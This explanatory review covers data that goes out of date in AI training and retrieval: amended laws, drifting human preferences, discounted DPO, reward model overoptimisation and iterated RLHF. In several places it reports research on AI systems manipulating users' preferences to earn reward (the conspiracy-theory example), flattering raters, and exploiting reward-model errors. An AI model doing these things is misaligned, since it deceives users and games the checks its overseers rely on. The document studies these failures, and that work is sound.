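*TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that strict filtering by date can make retrieval worse. The study created rules with successive amendments for laws, universities, companies and online services, and asked which version applied. On a ranking measure from 0 to 1, keyword search scored 0.209. Removing documents whose recorded dates didn't fit lowered the score to 0.168, but filtering with the correct dates from the answer key raised it to 0.332. The drop was therefore due to the recorded dates rather than the filter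 itself. Prior and colleagues avoided this problem by using a database with exact dates for each version and questions that stated when the events took place.

Nam and colleagues' own method, TimelyRAG, lowers a document's rank instead of removing it. If a rule is valid from s to e and the question concerns time t, the main part of the penalty depends on this distance:

distance = 0 if t lies between s and e; otherwise, the time from t to the nearer of s and e

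A rule that still applies has a distance of zero, however old it is. The full formula also uses the dates when the document and the question entered the system, and it gives time more weight when the question mentions a date. With keyword search, the formula raised the score from 0.209 to 0.282. A language model generated both the rules and the questions, so gains on real regulations could differ.

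Start and end dates can't always show which version of a rule applies. Nam and colleagues give the example of a university that changes its graduation requirements but lets students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old ones. A student who enrolled before 2021 and one who enrolled later then need different documents, even if they ask the same question on the same day. The retrieval system must store whom each version covers as well as when it was in force.

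A program cannot always tell from a legal text whether it is still in force. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, includes acts that repeal only part of an earlier act, correct an error in it or extend the period it is in force. Some acts replace a rule without mentioning it, so neither text gives an end date for a program to extract. Court decisions can also lose their force on appeal. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions, and describes detecting overturned cases automatically as an unsolved problem. The developers of its retrieval tool judged that searching case law alone was too unreliable for defence lawyers, and also included internal documents and public directives with alerts about overturned cases.

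## How people's recorded preferences change

Unlike a change in the law, a change in a person's preferences has no recorded date. Someone may stop liking short answers without noticing. To find out whether a stored preference still holds, a developer has to ask again, and a different answer can have several causes.

Suppose a user compares two chatbot responses in January and prefers the short one. In June she sees the same pair and prefers the long one. She may have been nearly indifferent, or tired on one of the two days. In that case the difference is noise and her preference hasn't changed. Both choices are equally good evidence of it, and the developer should ask her more often and average the results.

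Perhaps she has a new job that requires more detail, and she has changed her mind for good. This lasting change is called preference drift, and it makes the January answer stale, so the developer should replace that answer or give it less weight.

The chatbot may also have changed her preference, by giving her long answers for five months until she came to expect them. If so, her June answer accurately records what she wants now, but a developer who retrains on it rewards the chatbot for shaping her taste. Someone first has to decide whether that kind of influence is acceptable. All three cases concern what people want, and they are separate from the scoring errors that arise when the policy changes but people's wishes stay the same.

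### Repeated choices between kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents, past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the organ. Each session had 60 choices. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, including 132 who completed all five.

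For each repeated case, the researchers treated the patient a person chose more often as that person's usual answer, then counted how often the person chose the other patient. On average, this happened in 6% to 20% of answers, depending on the case. It was rarest when seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and more common when the facts were evenly split. People who weighed more of the facts also departed from their usual answer more often.

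At these rates, even a model that knew everyone's usual answers would mispredict 6% to 20% of their individual choices. Two answers from the same person to the same case disagree even more often, because either one can differ from that person's usual answer. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of doing so, the two disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

Random noise alone would produce the relationship between instability and how difficult a person found the case, which Keswani and colleagues cite as evidence that the instability isn't just noise. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a patient whose score is 2.75 points higher loses 6% of the time, and one whose score is 1.39 points higher loses 20% of the time. A person with fixed views would therefore reverse more choices on close cases. A better test would compare disagreements within a session, which are almost all noise, with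 disagreements between sessions, which also include any drift. The study's measure of response stability combines both kinds of disagreement.

The researchers' second measure gives some evidence of drift. For each person and session, they fitted a simple statistical model to the 60 choices and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Sampling error can't easily explain this, because it should reduce agreement by about the same amount at every gap. However, time accounted for little of the variation in agreement (rank correlation −0.12).

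Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median on both measures. This gave 147 people with stable answers and stable models, 153 who were unstable on both, and 104 who were stable on only one. For each person, they trained a small neural network on 80% of the choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together had a difference of 5 points, but it was less accurate for all groups.

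Errors also grew with time for the people who were unstable on both. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its error rate rose significantly in three of four cases. Constant noise would keep the error rate high without making it rise. People may have changed how they judged the patients or become more careless in later sessions.

People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the study went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or grown tired of reading eight facts per patient. A developer would want to learn from the first change and ignore the second, but can't tell them apart from people's choices alone.

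### What longer studies add

The kidney study allowed up to two weeks for its five sessions, but they took only about 8.4 days on average, with 45 hours between sessions. That is long enough to measure noise and quick adjustments, but slow change would be almost undetectable. If 5% of a person's answers changed permanently each year, only about 0.1% would change in a week, far less than the 6% to 20% that already differ from the person's usual answer.

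Asking people the same question three times, at longer intervals, helps to separate noise from drift. If their answers vary around fixed views, the first answer predicts the third about as well as the second does. If changes last, the second answer is the better predictor because it already includes some of the change. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared these two accounts on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the US General Social Survey and found that the answers fitted settled views better than continual updating. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to conflicting evidence from longer-running surveys, in which attitudes and values changed after major life transitions. Neither approach separates drift from an AI system's influence, which would require comparing its users with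 similar people who hadn't used it.

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, looked for changes in preferences around particular events. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys about everyday preferences, such as food, planning and work style. They also described an experience they had planned for the next two weeks, rated six preferences that it might affect, and rated them again at the next survey. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Participants picked preferences they expected to change, and some ratings would have moved without the event, so this figure isn't a general rate of drift. If events do cause much of the change, a label's age is a poor guide to whether it is out of date.

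Li and colleagues also tested whether language models notice such changes. They generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, who mentioned life events without stating the new preferences that followed. One user enjoyed philosophical discussion in the style of Socrates until she became a chief executive and wanted direct advice. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. When wrong about a preference that had changed, all 25 chose the outdated one more often than if their errors had been evenly spread. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points for two of the newest models, much as a stated end date helped models with outdated documents. However, the test assumes that each event brings the new preference its generator assigned. A real chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion, so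 an assistant that keeps the old preference until the user says otherwise isn't always wrong.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of chatbot preferences, found that old ratings were still useful. It went back to 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses about two years earlier, and 488 (92%) said that their earlier stated preferences about AI behaviour still held. This figure probably overstates stability, because endorsing an old statement is easier than making the same choices again.

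Kirk and colleagues got better evidence from a blind comparison. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the old ratings, then had the participants talk to the resulting models and to others without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the models trained on the old ratings to the ordinary version of Llama and to one given a description of the user in its prompt. But adapting a model to each person's own ratings was only marginally better than training it on everyone's. The trained models were also wordier and more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree), and they did more to build a relationship with the user. Much of the preference that lasted for two years may therefore have been a widely shared liking for such responses rather than individual taste.

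### Giving older answers less weight

If preferences drift, a developer can keep the old labels but let them count for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add such a discount to direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model, by making the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. For comparison i, with chosen response aᵢ and rejected response bᵢ, it calculates a margin:

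hᵢ = τ ln(π(aᵢ)/π_ref(aᵢ)) − τ ln(π(bᵢ)/π_ref(bᵢ))

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and τ (tau) sets the scale. The margin is large when training has made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns it into the probability of the recorded choice, σ(hᵢ) = 1/(1 + exp(−hᵢ)). Ordinary DPO minimises the sum of −ln σ(hᵢ) over all comparisons, old and new alike. Son and colleagues' version, non-stationary DPO, minimises

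loss = Σ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) × (−ln σ(hᵢ))

where T is the present time step, tᵢ is the step at which the person made comparison i, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Labels from the latest step, T − 1, have a weight of 1, and the weight shrinks by the same factor with each earlier step. If γ is 0.95 and a step is a month, a label one year older than the newest counts 0.95¹², or about 0.54. One that is two years older counts about 0.29.

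Son and colleagues tested this on simulated preference drift over 100 time steps. In one test, one automatic judge labelled the early comparisons and another labelled the later ones. When the judges disagreed on most comparisons and the switch came late, few labels reflected the new judge's preferences, and ordinary DPO mostly learned the old judge's. Across the tests with a sudden switch, the version of DPO that discounts older comparisons predicted current preferences up to 20 points more accurately.

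In a test of drift, the researchers moved survey answers step by step from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted version of direct preference optimization (DPO) reached more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to each prompt in ordinary DPO made little difference.

The right discount depends on how fast preferences move, which developers rarely know. In Son and colleagues' theoretical analysis, the formula for γ includes a limit on total drift. For one of their datasets, they calculated γ from the step at which the preferences switched, which a real developer wouldn't know.

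If preferences haven't moved, the discount wastes data. A standard formula estimates how many equally weighted labels a weighted set is worth:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The table applies it to a hypothetical developer who has collected the same number of labels every month for five years.

| γ per month | Weight after 1 year | Weight after 2 years | Effective data, out of 60 months |
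|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 1 | 1 | 60 months |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 58 months |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 36 months |
| 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 19 months |
| 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 9 months |

If a developer with five years of labels multiplies each label's weight by 0.95 for every month of its age, the estimates lose as much precision as if two years of labels had been discarded, and their random error grows by about 30%. Adding older labels hardly helps, because even an unlimited supply would give no more precision than 39 months of equally weighted labels.

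Giving older comparisons less weight reduces the effective amount of data, even when preferences haven't drifted. Son and colleagues found that their method still matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift, apparently because they had enough data. With γ at 0.95 over 100 steps, their 10,000 comparisons were equivalent to about 3,850 equally weighted ones. The loss would matter much more for a personal assistant with only a few dozen ratings from its user.

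Giving older answers less weight is also a mistake when the differences between sessions are noise. If the kidney participants' views were fixed, the best estimate would weight all their answers equally, and a model that favoured the latest session would mostly fit that session's random variation.

A system can also update its estimate of a person's preferences after each interaction, instead of storing labels and reweighting them. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) does this with summaries of product reviews, using the shopper's rating of each summary to adjust the next one. In the paper's simulations, the estimate follows a drifting preference with a lag.

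### When the system changes the person

An age discount assumes that the newest preference is the right target. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, because an AI system may have caused the preference to change. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system acts, the state of the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's state of mind θ (theta), which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can affect the next θ.

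In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state of mind, Bob scores the first exposure −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure +100. His total after one, two and three exposures is −100, 0 and +100. If the system's goal is to maximise the scores Bob gives at the time, and it plans at least three steps ahead, it does best by converting him, even though he would have objected at the start.

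Most people would call this manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. Something close to the reverse of Bob's story has already happened in an experiment by Costello and colleagues, which Tomašev and colleagues cite. Brief conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

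Designers therefore have to choose whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later person unhappy |
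| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | May permit very little action |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, and the system plans only one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
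| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach, none of which may prefer that the system did nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Training an AI system on a stored reward model can resemble using the initial-reward objective, which judges later outcomes by the user's original preferences. The system gains nothing by shifting the user toward new preferences, because the stored model doesn't include them, but it can still entrench harmful preferences the user already has. If a user is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will try to revive his interest if it fades. Retraining on fresh answers may not help, since he will again ask for conspiracy content.

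A system that optimizes for a person's initial preferences can also push the person away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he is by then unhappy with every step.

Carroll and colleagues say that the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons is closer to final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore get a higher rating by flattering the rater or hiding its faults. This would fit the sycophancy that Kirk and colleagues measured, although their experiment doesn't show that the chatbots changed anyone's preferences.

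The examples are deliberately simple, with known reward functions and only a few states. They prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. They also rely on a comparison with what the person would have wanted had the system done nothing, which is hard to establish for someone who uses a chatbot every day.

### Assistants that hold people to old values

In simulations published in July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues tested what happens if an assistant pulls people towards an out-of-date record of their values. Each simulation normally contained 1,000 user-assistant pairs and ran for 10,000 steps. Users adjusted their values to those of their neighbours and to a changing social environment. At every step, the assistant also moved its user's values part of the way back towards those it had on record.

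For a single user in an environment that changes at a steady rate, the researchers derived how far the user's values lag behind:

lag = (α + λ)/(λ × w) steps' worth of change

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is the fraction of the gap between its record and the user's values that the assistant closes at each step, and w is the speed at which the user adapts to the environment. With the study's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without the assistant's pull. If the assistant updated its record five times as fast, the lag would fall to 24 steps.

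The user may not notice the problem, because the gap between the user and the assistant's record stays at ten steps even when the pull is stronger. The assistant still seems to know the user well while both fall behind, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. After a sudden large change in the environment, users with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, but those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) remained poorly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

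The researchers also tried reducing the pull whenever a user's values were far from those that suited the environment. This worked best when the assistant also updated its record faster, because otherwise the outdated record later pulled the user back.

These results follow largely from the model's assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues assumed that assistants pull people towards their past values, and that some set of values is best suited to the environment at any time. Under those assumptions, a stronger pull must slow adaptation. The formula is still useful because it shows that an outdated record does more harm when the system holding it is persuasive. The proposed remedy is harder to apply to real people because it requires measuring which values they should move towards.

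### Asking again after people have used the advice

People usually rate a response before they have acted on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) proposed collecting a second rating later. Its browser extension, BITE, asks for a first rating when a conversation concerns a topic that may lead to action, such as travel, shopping or homework. When the user later opens an email on the same topic with similar wording, BITE shows the original conversation and asks whether the user would now rate it differently. It also asks permission to share the browsing history from the time in between.

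Eight people used BITE for two weeks and gave 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. Trust was the only one of five qualities to show a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), but five independent tests would produce at least one such result about 23% of the time even if nothing had changed. The question also prompts people to revise their ratings. The study shows that the method can work, but it doesn't establish how often people change their minds.

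The interviews help explain the revisions. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. She still preferred accurate answers but now knew this one was wrong, so her later rating was better evidence of what she had wanted all along. Another participant said the repeated surveys had made her more critical of the chatbot's flattery, so measuring preferences can also change them.

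### Present or earlier preferences

The user making a request now has to live with the result and usually knows more than when the old preference was recorded, as the participant with the repealed policy did. An assistant that overrides a current request because of an old record needs a reason to trust the record more, and often has none. Tomašev and colleagues also cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people's values in ways they could not have known beforehand. An assistant that holds its user to earlier values may steer them away from such experiences.

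Yet people sometimes state a preference so that it will outlast a change of mood. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant always obeys her latest request, it can't help her keep a resolution, but she couldn't change her mind if it always obeyed the first.

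Earlier preferences have another advantage when a system may have influenced the later ones, because a judgement that someone made before using a chatbot can't be a product of that chatbot. In immediate judgements, people can also favour qualities that they would reject on reflection, which is Kirk and colleagues' worry about sycophancy. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes, as a compromise, that a person's choices should reflect a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values, though someone still has to set the weights.

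For everyday tastes, such as the length of an answer, it seems reasonable to follow the user's current preference once they have expressed it often enough to rule out noise, because a mistake does little harm and the user can correct it. An earlier or more considered preference deserves more weight if the user set it as a safeguard or if the change benefits the system.

A recorded choice between A and B doesn't show which of these cases applies. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers should also ask people for their reasons. In the kidney study, those reasons might have shown whether the participants who came to rely on fewer facts had made up their minds or were tired.

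## How a reward model falls behind the policy it scores

A reward model can go out of date even if people's preferences don't change, because training moves the policy away from the responses that raters compared. This covariate shift can increase the reward model's error rate severalfold.

Suppose a reward model misjudges 5% of short answers and 30% of long ones, because the raters saw few long ones. At first only 5% of the policy's answers are long, so the overall error rate is

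0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%

If long answers tend to score well, training makes the policy write more of them. Once 80% of its answers are long, the error rate is

0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 30% = 25%

The reward model and its error rate on each kind of answer haven't changed, so a developer who keeps testing it on the original mix of answers will still measure an error rate of about 6%.

### Measured reward and true quality

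Tracking this error during training would require new human judgements at every stage, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by treating the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained a policy on a smaller model's scores and tracked the scores from both models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

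To measure how far a policy had moved, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the policy writes, one takes the logarithm of how much more likely the response is now than under the starting policy, then averages over responses. If every response is ten times as likely as before, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

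gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it disappears. The formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β). The policy is therefore best at 1/e, or about 37%, of the distance at which all the improvement is gone.

In Gao and colleagues' study, larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Developers often add a penalty that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Here the penalty acted like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at any given divergence from that starting point, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

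### Unfamiliar responses and the search for errors

One reason the measured reward can diverge from true quality is that the reward model was trained on comparisons of responses unlike those the policy now produces. This would cause trouble even if the policy had changed for unrelated reasons, such as the developer switching to another language model. In that case the reward model would make more mistakes, but it might underrate responses about as often as it overrated them.

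The other cause is optimisation, which favours responses that the reward model overrates. This happens even when every response comes from the original policy. Suppose a program takes 16 such responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen response scores on average 2.5 above the mean, but half of that gain is error and its true quality is only 1.25 above the mean.

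But in this calculation, true quality still rises whenever the score does. Gao and colleagues use this reasoning to show that selecting on well-behaved random error can't by itself explain why the gold score fell. Either the errors have more extreme values than the calculation assumes, or they change as the policy changes. The second explanation is plausible because a feature such as length may accompany quality in the old responses but stop doing so once the policy produces too much of it. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards the responses the reward model has the least evidence about.

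Collecting more comparisons of the old policy's responses may not solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model which can't reproduce human judgements exactly will fit most closely the kinds of response that are common in its training data. The best fit for the old policy's responses is generally not the best fit for the new policy's, even with unlimited data. The argument doesn't apply to a reward model that can represent human judgements perfectly, but developers can't count on having one.

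### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true improvement that a set of comparisons can support:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The part with M follows from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and they provide no information about any others. The best of N normally distributed values lies at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further can't bring any improvement that the data support.

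The useful distance grows very slowly with the amount of data. If p is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of 5.3 nats and 100,000 support 7.6 nats. Doubling the divergence from 5.3 nats would take about 200 times as many comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The exact distances are less reliable than the shape of the curve, because the derivation assumes that the quality of one response provides no information about another's, whereas real reward models generalise. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than picking the best of several responses.

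### Reweighting the old comparisons

A developer can adapt a reward model to the current policy without asking anyone for new judgements. Ackermann and colleagues do this by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the policy writes now, a technique called importance weighting. For a comparison between responses A and B, the weight is

w = (π_now(A) / π_old(A)) × (π_now(B) / π_old(B))

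where π_old is the probability of a response under the policy that wrote it and π_now its probability under the current policy. The full formula also includes the probability that a rater prefers A to B, once above the line and once below. It cancels out because the method assumes that people's preferences have not changed. Importance weighting therefore can't correct for preference drift.

The procedure has four steps:

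1. Train a reward model on comparisons of the initial policy's responses.
2. Train the policy on its scores for a fixed period, 100,000 responses in the main experiments.
3. Calculate the weights and retrain the reward model on the same comparisons.
4. Continue training the policy with the new reward model, and penalise it for moving away from its current state instead of its original one.

Steps 3 and 4 can then be repeated. The table shows how often a gold reward model scored the trained policy's response higher than a reference response. "Ordinary" means standard reinforcement learning with a single reward model.

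| Task and policy | Ordinary | Two reward models | Three reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. Only the first row of the table averages several runs. Using three reward models increased training time only from 549 to 653 minutes, because most of the time is spent generating responses.

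### When the weights become too uneven

Importance weights work badly if the policy has changed a lot. In the invented example, long answers went from 5% of the policy's output to 80%, so they are 16 times as common. A comparison between two long answers gets a weight of 16 × 16 = 256, while one between two short answers gets 0.04. Only one old comparison in 400 is between two long answers, but these comparisons carry 64% of the total weight.

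The formula for the effective number of labels also applies to age discounts. With these weights, 10,000 comparisons are equivalent to only about 61 equally weighted ones. Even the 278,496 comparisons that Ackermann and colleagues used would be equivalent to about 1,700, fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do noticeably better than chance.

Real weights are far more uneven, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the current policy makes each token 10% more likely, a pair of 100-token responses gets a combined weight of about 190 million. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward model's error. The bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, and its main sampling term shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is ten times as high, it therefore takes about a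 hundred times as many comparisons to offset the increase.

They dealt with this by raising each weight to the power of 0.001. That turns 190 million into 1.02, which is barely different from no weighting. Other powers up to 0.03 also beat ordinary training, with no clear trend. It is therefore unclear how much the weighting contributed.

A separate test suggests that updating the reward model contributed less than the headline results imply. In a single run on summaries with Pythia 1B, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Keeping the old reward model and changing only the penalty, to measure distance from a more recent policy, raised this to 67.5%. The full method with three reward models reached 71.7%. The changed penalty thus accounted for about two thirds of the gain. The remaining four points are hard to judge from one run, since results in the main experiment varied by two to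 three points between runs.

There is no fixed threshold at which weights become unusable. A developer can calculate the effective number of comparisons before retraining, and if it is lower than a reward model needs to learn the task, collecting new comparisons is the better choice. Weighting also can't help with a kind of response that is absent from the old data.

### MetaRM

Another way to adapt a reward model is to train it on the new responses without labeling them. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* that as training went on, the reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt. They took this as a sign that the model could no longer tell the responses apart. Their method, MetaRM, trains the reward model to spread out its scores on new responses while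 still fitting the old comparisons.

It starts by sampling several responses to each prompt from the current policy and measuring how much their scores differ:

J = (2/k²) × Σ σ(|r(sᵢ) − r(sⱼ)|)

The sum covers every pair among the k responses to a prompt, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the function 1/(1 + exp(−x)). With five responses, J is 0.4 if all the scores are equal and approaches 0.8 as they move apart. Each training step then works as follows:

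1. Calculate J on a batch of new responses.
2. Make a temporary copy of the reward model and adjust its parameters slightly to increase J.
3. Measure how badly the copy fits a batch of old comparisons, and calculate which change in its parameters would improve the fit.
4. Apply that change to the original reward model and discard the copy.

According to Dou and colleagues, this procedure gives an old comparison more influence when learning from it would also help the reward model separate the new responses. Using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they alternated between adapting the reward model and training the policy. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's response to the starting model's. The remaining cases include ties.

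| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 39% | 51% |
| 2 | 65% | 62% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 73% | 67% |
| 4 | 64% | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | – | – | 72% |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so a drop of five or six points could be chance. But win rates from human raters also fell in the last round of all three tasks, which makes a real decline more likely. MetaRM's best round won 65% of helpfulness comparisons against ordinary reinforcement learning and lost 5%. On summaries, it won 62% and lost 31%. The comparison slightly favours MetaRM because the researchers picked its best round after seeing the results.

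A larger spread of scores doesn't mean the ranking is correct. J depends only on the size of each score difference, so a reward model that ranked every pair of new responses wrongly could get the same value as one that ranked them all correctly. Only the old comparisons indicate which response is better. Similar scores may also be right, since Dou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made the policy's responses much less varied, and responses that resemble each other should often get similar scores.

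*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also uses unlabelled responses to adapt the reward model continually while the policy trains. It reports faster training and better results on a separate test set.

### New comparisons in every round

Unlike reweighting and MetaRM, iterated training adds human judgements of the new responses. In each round, raters compare responses from the latest policy, the developer trains a new reward model, and the policy trains on its scores. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied how best to organise these rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ran four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 million, and a gold model of 7 billion in place of the raters. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and they repeated almost every set-up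 eight times with different random starting values.

They varied three choices that a developer has to make in every round.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the new reward model | All rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, kept to the size of one round; the latest round only | Pooling gave the highest gold scores; the sample was slightly better than the latest round alone |
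| Reward function | The latest reward model; the average score from all models so far; the lowest score from any of them; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference between the latest model, the average score and averaged parameters |
| Starting policy | The original policy; a blend of earlier policies; the latest policy | The original was most reliable; the blend improved steadily; the latest did worst |

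Every data choice compared did better than a single round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large distances.

Pooling gives the reward model four times as much data by the fourth round, which probably explains most of pooling's advantage. The sample and the latest round contain the same number of comparisons and gave similar results, so the amount of data seems to matter more than the mix of old and new. But pooling makes each reward model take longer to train than the one before. It was safe here because the gold model stayed fixed. With human raters, some older labels might no longer reflect what people want.

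Combining reward models was a poor substitute for pooling when the reward models had 70 million parameters. But with 160 million parameters, by the fourth round, using the average or lowest score worked almost as well as pooling. Both methods require running every earlier reward model during training, which takes more memory and time.

The choice of starting policy affected later rounds. A policy that had overoptimised in one round carried its faults into the next, and its responses had become so uniform that further training had little variety to work with. When Wolf and colleagues always continued from the latest policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original policy discards the latest policy but keeps all the comparisons, so the new policy trains with a better reward model and without the earlier faults. Restarting also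 limits how much a policy can gain from long training.

Most set-ups improved little after the third round, and a small gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores remained after the fourth. The study used very small models and few prompts. A developer of a large chatbot might need more or fewer rounds, so the study's ranking of the choices is more useful than its count of rounds.

### A separate lag in asynchronous training

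Training can also use out-of-date responses, a problem that even a perfect reward model would not fix. Ordinary reinforcement learning finishes updating the policy on one batch of responses before generating the next, which leaves some machines idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by having one group of machines generate responses while another updates the policy. The responses therefore come from a version of the policy that is several updates old.

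Developers accept the lag because it saves time. *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024) reports training about 40% faster than with the ordinary method at the same quality, as judged by GPT-4, and 68% faster on mathematics problems. A workshop version, *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning*, found that an online form of direct preference optimisation was the most robust to old responses of the training methods it compared.

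The lag has two parts, which *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates:

average lag = average lag built up during writing + lag while waiting for use

The policy on the machines writing a long response may change before the response is finished. Suppose version 100 writes the first half, version 102 writes the second half, and the program uses the response when the policy is at version 106. The writing lag averages one version and the waiting lag is four, for a total of five. A shorter queue would reduce only the waiting lag.

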